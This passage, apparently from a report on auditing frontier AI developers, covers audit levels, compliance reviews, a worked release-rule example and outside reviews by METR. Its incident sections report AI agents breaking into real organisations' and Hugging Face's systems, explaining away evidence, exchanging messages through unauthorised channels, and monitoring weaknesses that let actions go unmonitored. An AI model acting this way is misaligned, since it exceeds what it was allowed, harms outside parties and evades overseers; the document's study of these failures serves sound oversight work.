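
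*Boundary mismatch* occurs when a company guards its public service well and its internal systems badly. For example, its filters may block every dangerous request from customers while a stolen staff password is enough to copy the model's weights. The thief could then run the model without any filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen, and think there have probably been more thefts that the public doesn't know about.

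An evaluator could avoid some of these errors by testing every model in the company, released or not. But that requires a complete list, and someone has to check it. One way is to compare the list with the company's computing records, much as an auditor could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its output of implants. If the listed models account for only 70% of the computing the company used, the auditor should ask what it did with the rest. Checking the list in this way is already a process audit. Testing a model also doesn't show whether someone could steal it.

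### Evaluations that go out of date

*Configuration drift* can make an evaluation misleading even if the model stays the same, because the company keeps changing the instructions, filters and tools around it. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March, when it can only answer questions. In April the company lets it send emails and loosens a filter that annoyed customers. The March result now describes a version that nobody uses any more.

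Brundage and colleagues call current assessments one-off "snapshots" and say that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. New models also replace old ones quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of about one major release every 110 days. If an evaluator takes two months after a release to test the model and publish the results, the next release is less than two months away.

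Automatic daily tests would help with drift, but not with dangers that nobody had thought to test for, and outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of the results. If a company runs an evaluation twelve times and publishes the most reassuring run, the published figure may be accurate but misleading. A process auditor can compare it with the record of all twelve runs and ask who decided which one to publish. Model evaluations are therefore more useful when someone has also audited how the company conducts them.

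### Whether governance changes more slowly

Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels of an AI company and an audit that combines all three. They wrote about internal auditors, but most of their reasoning also applies to external auditors.

| What the auditor examines | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: dangerous abilities, reliability of filters | Quickly | High | High |
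| Systems: access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance: who decides, who can object, what the board sees | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slowly | High | Medium |

Model-level audits need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date quickly because people keep inventing ways around the safeguards. System-level auditors can borrow methods from ordinary IT audits. Governance auditors mainly need interviews and documents, and their findings last longer because companies seldom change who has the final say over a release.

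These ratings are the judgement of Gomez and colleagues, who did not measure how long findings stayed accurate. Some recent evidence suggests that the ratings overstate how stable a developer's processes are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was creating training environments, the tasks used to train a model, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. An audit of the review process in March would have been out of date by May.

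The premise is therefore only relatively true. A rule about who approves a release may last for years, while a procedure for checking training environments may last for months. Both last longer than a test result that can expire in a week, but a developer's processes could still change enough to make even an annual audit out of date.

It is also easier to examine a company's governance than to judge whether it works. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but staff had not fixed known flaws in its software. An auditor who only read the policies could have given the company a good report.

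### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

One real failure can serve as a rough test of what each kind of audit could find. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside evaluation company had built the test environments, which were meant to be sealed but had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

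The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after learning of a similar incident at OpenAI. Two of the three organisations could be reached at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

A model evaluation could not have found the open connection, because the fault was in the environment and not in the model, but it could have found the models' willingness to go on attacking. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Its fuller assessment, published in September, concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, because it had never run an exercise that combined these conditions. When it built one afterwards,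 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

A governance audit that relied on documents would probably have missed the connection as well, since even the models' instructions stated that there was no internet access. Interviews might have worked better, because an auditor could have asked people at both companies who was responsible for checking that the environment was sealed, and perhaps learned that each company thought the other had done it.

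An audit of the systems was the most likely to find the fault. An auditor could have spent a few minutes trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment. Even if the connection had been closed that day, an auditor who listed the barriers, as Britain's offshore inspectors did, would have found a weakness in the design. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It had no reliable way to verify that the environment was sealed off, and it did not monitor the tests closely enough to stop one that went wrong.

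However, it is easy to name the right check afterwards. Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort in April to strengthen its security, but says this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". An outside auditor might have missed them too, especially if the audit covered only Anthropic's own systems. The case shows that a process audit could have found the fault, but not that a typical one would have.

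A small piece of evidence also suggests that outside scrutiny helps. While gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

### Whether good processes make a developer safer

The argument still depends on good processes leading to less harm, and no study seems to have compared frontier developers' safety processes with later outcomes. Certified factories tend to have somewhat fewer injuries, but that is weak evidence that a developer's release committee can prevent a catastrophe. AI safety is also a younger field than factory safety. An auditor of a gas platform knows that a closed valve stops gas, but researchers are still unsure which training methods reliably make a model safe.

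Severe accidents are also too rare for such a study, as they are in heavy industry. If five developers with good processes each had a 1% chance of a severe accident per year, and five with poor processes each had a 2% chance, the expected number of accidents over ten years would be only 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second.

Researchers can instead test whether a particular process affects how models behave. Anthropic tested its checks on training environments by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several others that Anthropic had released, did not behave as badly.

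This is useful evidence that careless checking can make a model more dangerous. But the company ran the experiment on itself, and the attacks were simulated. The experiment also compared deliberately bad training with normal training, so it doesn't measure how much safer a model becomes when a developer replaces a mediocre review process with a good one.

Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. An auditor could have a specialist recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings. This would test whether the control works, not just whether the company has a form for recording warnings.

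A bad finding is also easier to act on than a good one. If an auditor discovers that nobody checks whether a test environment is sealed, the company should fix this without waiting for a study of developers' accident rates. But an audit that finds no such faults gives outsiders only modest grounds for believing that the company's models are safe.

### Who decides what counts as safe

Developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can choose criteria they expect to meet. Those criteria can still constrain a developer somewhat, provided that someone else applies them, because an outside auditor can find that the developer has not met them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's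 own early-warning threshold.

The problem is worse when a company faithfully follows a bad policy. A framework might let a developer release a model that could help make a biological weapon, as long as the chief executive signs a statement that a competitor has released a similar one. If staff run every test, record the alarming results and obtain the signature, an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework will find nothing wrong.

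Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, as well as judge companies against regulation and industry best practice. This would catch the signature rule. It would work less well against a mistake the whole industry shares, because best practice comes mostly from the developers themselves. If they all set their thresholds too high, each would still meet the standard.

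Auditors who set their own criteria also face the same difficulty as public auditors who judge a government programme. They can answer technical questions, such as whether a filter works, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk of a disaster the public should accept, because that is a political question. Governments should set that limit. Until they do, an auditor can at least report what a framework permits. A finding that a company followed its policy is much more informative if the auditor adds that the policy allows the release of models with a particular ability.

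### Process audits and technical tests together

Process audits could also displace technical tests, even though most of the problems that HSE sampled in offshore safety cases were technical, not managerial. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the least costly and the least disruptive to releases, so a developer might prefer them. It could offer an auditor a week of interviews and a folder of policies instead of access to its models, and a regulator with little money might accept. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up checking what is simplest to understand instead of what is most dangerous.

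Most outside work on frontier models is currently technical, so some more attention to processes would not have to reduce testing. But a law that required only a process audit could draw effort away from testing, particularly while so few people are qualified to do the tests.

It is best to audit outputs and processes together, as Brundage and colleagues and Gomez and colleagues both propose. Suppose a company claims that its filters against biological weapons run whenever anyone uses its models. The auditor first asks for a list of all the ways to reach a model, including those for staff and contractors, and checks it against the access records. A technical tester then uses each route to send a harmless request that should trigger the filter. Done properly, this would probably have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor chats. The test would have shown that the filter wasn't running on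 those chats if they were on the list, and the access records should have revealed them if they weren't.

In the case of the misconfigured evaluations, each kind of work would also have left a problem that the other addresses. Sealing the environment would have protected the three organisations but left the models just as reckless. Better training might have made the models stop sooner, but the company would still have been testing them with open internet access.

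Gomez and colleagues rate the combined audit as expensive, but they expect some savings when auditors plan the work together and share evidence. If there isn't enough money to examine everything this way, it seems better to check both the process and the result for a few important claims than to review every policy without testing anything.

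## How an audit of a developer's safety processes works

An auditor needs settled criteria before testing a developer's safety claims. The main source is the developer's own safety framework, and audits against laws and codes of practice often rely on it too. For example, OpenAI intends its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An auditor assessing compliance with either would therefore spend much of the time checking whether OpenAI follows its own framework. OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently, so the auditor needs to establish at the start which document applies.

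Industry practice gives auditors less to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that evaluation results are hard to compare because of a lack of technical standards for evaluating dangerous abilities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that there are no agreed procedures for auditing AI security, so regulators have no way to evaluate compliance and companies have no way to demonstrate it.

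The criteria also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version in less than five months. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Developers announced these changes, but *Silent Revision* (2026) studies changes to safety frameworks that developers did not disclose. An auditor should keep a dated copy of every version and judge each decision by the version in force that day, so that a company can't pass its audit by deleting a rule it has broken.

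### Clauses that an auditor can and cannot test

OpenAI's framework has two neighbouring clauses about releasing models, and an auditor could test one of them much more easily than the other.

In the more precise clause, OpenAI says that it will "document a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The document must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. An auditor can ask for this document for each model and check whether it lists any such conditions. Two auditors would almost certainly agree on the answer. (The clause would be better still if it said that the document must exist before the release.)

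In the vaguer clause, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. The framework describes tiers of dangerous ability and mentions safety margins, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can find out who judged the risk and what evidence they had. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, so the clause is not a reliable criterion under ISAE 3000.

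Including a number in a threshold doesn't always make it easy to audit. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as "within a factor of 5". An auditor could compare the cost of running a model with the researchers' salaries, but whether the model could do all their work would remain a matter of judgement until someone tried it.

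Companies can make some vague commitments testable by rewriting them as if-then rules. An earlier Anthropic policy said that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before a final decision, so the company would comply whether or not it asked. An auditor could test a rule such as "If a model scores within ten points of the threshold, we will consult two outside experts before deciding." Auditors can also list the commitments that were too vague to test, so that readers know that "no violations found" covers, say, 30 of the framework's 50 commitments.

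### Six choices before the work starts

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe six questions that a company has to answer when it commissions such an audit. They call it a *compliance review*, because the reviewer assesses whether the company follows its framework and leaves aside whether the framework is good enough. They suggest three levels of ambition:

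| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What can they see? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Also its procedures, plus staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| How do they judge compliance? | By the framework's own wording | By a short list of controls | By a detailed list of controls |
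| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key parties | A summary, with detailed results for key parties |
| What must wait if the company fails? | Nothing | Certain actions, until a few key areas comply | Certain actions, until a broader set of key areas complies |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

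The Big Four have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know frontier AI but have less of that experience, so the more ambitious versions combine the two. Homewood and colleagues also consider law firms, whose findings may be protected by attorney-client privilege. They count this as an advantage, although it mainly benefits the company. The company need not choose the auditor alone. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

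An auditor can draw on four kinds of information about a company. *Structural* information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. *Procedural* information includes written instructions, internal reports and approval emails. *Operational* information comes from interviews, walkthroughs and sitting in on meetings, and *technical* information comes from system logs, evaluation results and the auditor's own tests. An auditor can judge the design of many controls from structural and procedural information. Gomez and colleagues point out that without operational information, the auditor can't establish whether the controls work in practice.

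The auditor can judge compliance with each commitment as written or first translate it into controls. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. The controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the possible threats every quarter, and meeting after each release. The auditor tests a random selection of the controls. Translating commitments into controls makes the audit more exact, but companies may then improve their metrics without improving their defences. *AI Security Priorities* warns of this problem in security audits.

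The choices also depend on one another. For example, there is little point in hiring an evaluation firm if the auditor can see only organisation charts and board minutes. Homewood and colleagues think the minimalist and more ambitious approaches are both feasible for a company's first review. In the minimalist approach, an accounting firm would compare the company's documents with loosely worded promises, and the company could then announce that it had been reviewed. This would be of little use to outsiders. The more ambitious approach seems to be the minimum an auditor would need to find a gap between policy and practice, because it is the first to include staff interviews.

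### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they can give a reader. Auditors at higher levels rely less on what they are told, check more for themselves, and begin to allow for the possibility that the company is lying.

| Level | Duration | Access | Typical work | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Models through an API; organisation chart; written statements by the company | Tests of dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
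| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internals; samples of test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own evaluations; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence; selective reporting of results; unfollowed policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
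| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also computing hardware and tamper-evident logs | Unannounced inspections by several independent teams; hardware tests | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

(An API is a connection through which software sends requests to a model, so an AAL-1 auditor can question the model but can't look inside it.)

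AAL-1 is mainly an output audit with a few questions about management, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not consider it an audit. AAL-2 is the first level that tests whether staff follow the company's rules. In one of the paper's sample conclusions for this level, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". At AAL-4, the auditor would need the level of certainty required to verify an arms-control treaty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day use AAL-4 audits to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

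They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they wrote that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

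Under this proposal, auditors would also state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model's version and its safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed materially. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they occur, and use software to watch for daily changes.

### Dividing the work with internal auditors

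An internal audit unit could do some of this work more cheaply, because its staff are at the company all year. Its head reports to the board and should not answer to the teams that build or release models. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues argue that internal auditors could take on this role.

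A company can staff its internal audit entirely with employees, hire a firm to do the whole job, or keep a small team that brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues think the last arrangement offers the best balance. Internal auditors know how the company works, can see its most sensitive material with less risk of leaks, and can check months later whether managers fixed a problem. Outside specialists can supply skills the team lacks and make its findings more credible. The company has to make clear who is responsible for each finding, or each group may assume the other is following it up.

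Internal auditors might check every month who has permission to copy a model's weights. Once a year, an independent outside auditor would repeat a sample of those checks and, if the results matched, rely on the internal auditors' other checks. The outside auditor would still need to do some original tests, since internal auditors may overlook the same problems as the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give people outside it credible assurance by itself.

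Internal auditors can also respond quickly to a new problem. A focused review can take six to eight weeks, though it gives only limited assurance. Finding people with the right skills may be harder, because the obvious candidates already work on the company's safety team and should not audit tests they recently designed.

### Sharing secrets with an auditor

Developers have good reason to worry about what auditors see. A report on weak points in a filter would help anyone trying to get past it, and giving an auditor access to a model's weights could create another way to steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though these were not necessarily auditors.

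Other industries protect confidential information with a *clean room*, a guarded reading room or isolated computer system where auditors can examine documents but cannot take copies away. The company records which files the auditors open. It may also let only two or three members of the audit team see the most sensitive material. Those members tell their colleagues whether the material supports the company's claim, without repeating the details.

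The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them well. A secure testing setup should therefore hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried such a setup with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in regular use.

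Sometimes a company will still refuse access. Gomez and colleagues say that the auditor should then give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company refuses without a good reason. The auditor can also ask who inside the company already has access to the material. For example, Anthropic removes sensitive details from its published safety roadmap but gives the full version to all its full-time employees. It would be hard to argue that the full version is too secret for a vetted auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

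### What a safety case adds

A list of controls doesn't explain why they should make a model safe, but a safety case does. Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model will not make a biological attack significantly more likely. It supports this with three smaller claims:

- Filters block nearly all dangerous requests.
- The company soon finds and bans people who get past the filters.
- Nobody can steal the model and run it without filters.

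An auditor can check the evidence for each claim and look for ways the argument could fail. For instance, the filter tests might all be genuine but cover only the public website and miss a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor chats.

The Frontier Model Forum lists common faults in safety cases, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety and assuming the conclusion. It also notes that safety cases describe how safeguards should work and may include little about how they perform. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, AAL-2 auditors would therefore verify most or all parts of a safety case directly. Brundage and colleagues also suggest research towards a single safety and security case for a whole company.

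Arguments can adapt to new models more easily than fixed rules can. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold because, according to the company, nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards will be needed. The company also acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. A safety case gives the auditor more to examine, but someone still has to decide when the argument is strong enough.

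### Checking a release rule

A hypothetical developer's framework requires staff to test the final version of each model before releasing it to customers. The test has 200 questions on knowledge useful for making biological weapons. If the model scores 40% or more, the release must wait until the company's safety committee has approved extra filters. The company released eight models last year. Five scored far below 40%, one scored 37%, and two scored above 40% and went to the committee.

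The auditor first asks whether the rule's design would prevent a dangerous release if everyone obeyed it. The rule has two gaps. It doesn't cover models that only the company's own staff use, and it doesn't specify which score counts if staff run the test more than once.

The auditor then does a walkthrough of one of the two releases that went to the committee. An engineer shows how she copied the finished model to the test server, how the committee received the score, and how the chair's approval unlocked the release software. The auditor asks what would happen if the chair were on holiday. The engineer says that four senior managers can override the lock, which the written procedure does not mention.

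The auditor then examines the records of all eight releases and, for each, compares the digital fingerprint of the model that staff tested with that of the model on the public servers. This fingerprint is a code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. For the two models that needed approval, the auditor also compares the time of approval with the time of the first customer request, using the server logs because the committee's minutes could have been written later. The fingerprints match, each approval came before the first customer request, and the override log shows no overrides.

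A tester mentions in an interview that the model with the reported score of 37% had scored 42% the day before, which the records did not show. The team had suspected a fault in the scoring software, so it ran the test again and reported only the second result. Nobody on the committee knew about the first result. The auditor also asks committee members what a score of 37% means and which dangers the test could miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that existing proposals for AI audits do not cover whether the people involved understand the systems. That seems a serious omission, because a committee can follow its procedure perfectly without understanding what it is approving.

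Finally, the auditor repeats the test on the same version of the model, using a separate copy of the scoring software, and gets 41%. A score near 40% on a 200-question test can easily vary by a few points by chance, so the three results don't show that anyone falsified a score. But they average exactly 40%, and the auditor finds no fault in the original software that would justify ignoring the first run. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating evaluations whose results fall close to a threshold, where a small difference can change the decision.

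Whether this release broke the rule depends on which run counts, which the rule doesn't specify. The auditor reports that the company followed the rule's wording in all eight cases, but that a design fault allowed one borderline model through without committee review. A stricter auditor might call this a violation. Either way, the company should count the first valid run or the average of several, and send the committee every result.

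### What eight releases can show

Suppose the auditor is right to accept all eight releases. The finding that the company followed its rule last year has no sampling error, because the auditor examined every release. But outsiders usually want to know whether the company can be trusted to follow the rule next time. To assess that, the auditor can treat the eight releases as a sample of a continuing process and use the same arithmetic as for a sample of payments.

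With no exceptions in eight releases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 31%, because a process that failed 31% of the time would still get through eight releases without a failure about 5% of the time (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). The evidence about the committee is weaker, because only two releases needed its approval, and two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 78% at the same confidence level.

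Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 releases without a failure, or more than seven years at this company's pace. By then the company would probably have replaced both the test and the committee. The calculation also assumes that all releases are alike, but staff may be more tempted to break the rule when a competitor has just launched a better model.

A better option than waiting for more releases is to test the release software directly. The auditor tries to publish a dummy model without approval in a copy of the system. If the software blocks it, and reliable records show that nobody changed the relevant code or settings during the year, that one test is good evidence that the software would have blocked unapproved releases all year. The same approach won't work for decisions that depend on people, since a committee that rejects a release in May might approve the same release in June.

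The auditor can also examine steps that happen more often than releases. The company might run 600 safety tests a year, and the auditor could pick 59 at random and check whether staff recorded and reported each result. This would give much better evidence of whether staff tend to leave out unwelcome scores, though not of whether the committee would stop a release.

When assessing the committee, an auditor learns more from cases in which following the rule was expensive, such as models that scored near the limit, releases with a launch date already announced, and models that the company delayed or abandoned. Holding back a profitable model for six weeks is stronger evidence of the committee's authority than five releases that passed easily.

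A drill can test a situation that hasn't occurred yet. With the board's permission, the auditor could arrange for the committee to receive a false score of 55% for a model due out that Friday, and see whether anyone stops the release. The auditor would have to be ready to end the drill before it did harm, and staff would learn to expect it if the auditor repeated it often. The auditor can also attend the next real release. People may follow the rules more carefully while an auditor is watching, but Homewood and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage when a review coincides with a risky decision.

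## What outside reviews of AI developers have examined

The auditor in the release rule example could read every test record, question the committee and try out the release software. Reviewers of real developers have had less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. But since 2025 several reviewers, most of them from METR, have seen internal records and spoken to staff, and their work gives some idea of what is feasible.

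### The gpt-oss review

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone could download and retrain. To find out whether someone could make it dangerous, OpenAI's researchers retrained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then tested whether it reached the "High" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

METR (2025) and other outsiders reviewed the method. They read a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on an older model, and then met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

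METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, while METR counted eight. One change concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. It also added training examples that resembled the test more closely.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. METR could therefore judge whether the tests were thorough, but not whether OpenAI had applied its thresholds correctly. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication, and asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier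 draft. The comparison concerned these thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### The first sabotage risk report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as putting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether the evidence supports this conclusion, much as an auditor would with a safety case. Over about ten weeks, METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of data from earlier tests.

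METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm in writing. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the models in training for writing down misaligned thoughts in their step-by-step reasoning. A model trained that way might learn to leave such thoughts out, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would then miss them. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report.

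To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them privately. METR interviewed only one person before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had overstated how well its tests could rule out hidden misaligned reasoning. A draft of METR's review listed 23 problems with the report, six of them significant. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the final version listed 12, three of them significant. METR saw Anthropic's answers to the checklist and some technical details of its training, neither of which is public, and considered the redactions in the report reasonable. Anthropic checked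 METR's review for confidential information and changed nothing.

### Later risk reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It had access to five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published its assessments of both versions with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can therefore see what changed, which they could not do from a final verdict alone. In May, METR reviewed a section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report in the same way.

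METR also ran a pilot in February and March that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, ran to 186 pages and covered four kinds of threat, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. METR published a review of the section on misalignment in October and a review of the section on automated research in November. The November review raised doubts about the company's early-warning threshold. When the report appeared, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

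### Attacking the monitoring systems

Developers use monitoring systems to check what AI agents do inside the company and flag suspicious actions. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, did similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but had escorts and used OpenAI's devices. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored.

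OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An auditor of a monitoring system needs to come back and check the fixes.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff and a Redwood researcher to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the hacking test contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreed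 scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test the new set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

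The investigators learned a little about OpenAI's processes, relying mostly on the company's own account. Agents had been misusing an internal store of software packages to exchange messages, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were using the new copy to exchange messages. Several researchers said these models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May.

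A process auditor would ask who approved the restart, what they knew about the earlier message boards, and what they had checked. Wijk and colleagues could not answer these questions within the scope of their review. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they pointed out, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell what the investigators would have written without it. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report on the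 incident, which the investigators did not see before publication or try to confirm.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

An *embedded assessor* works inside a developer for weeks or months. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Negotiations over the details were difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

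By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

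Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of the August risk report, is in the lowest.

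These terms are much better than those of the earlier reviews, but redactions can still leave readers with little to judge, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's use of AI in research.

### OpenAI's four agreements

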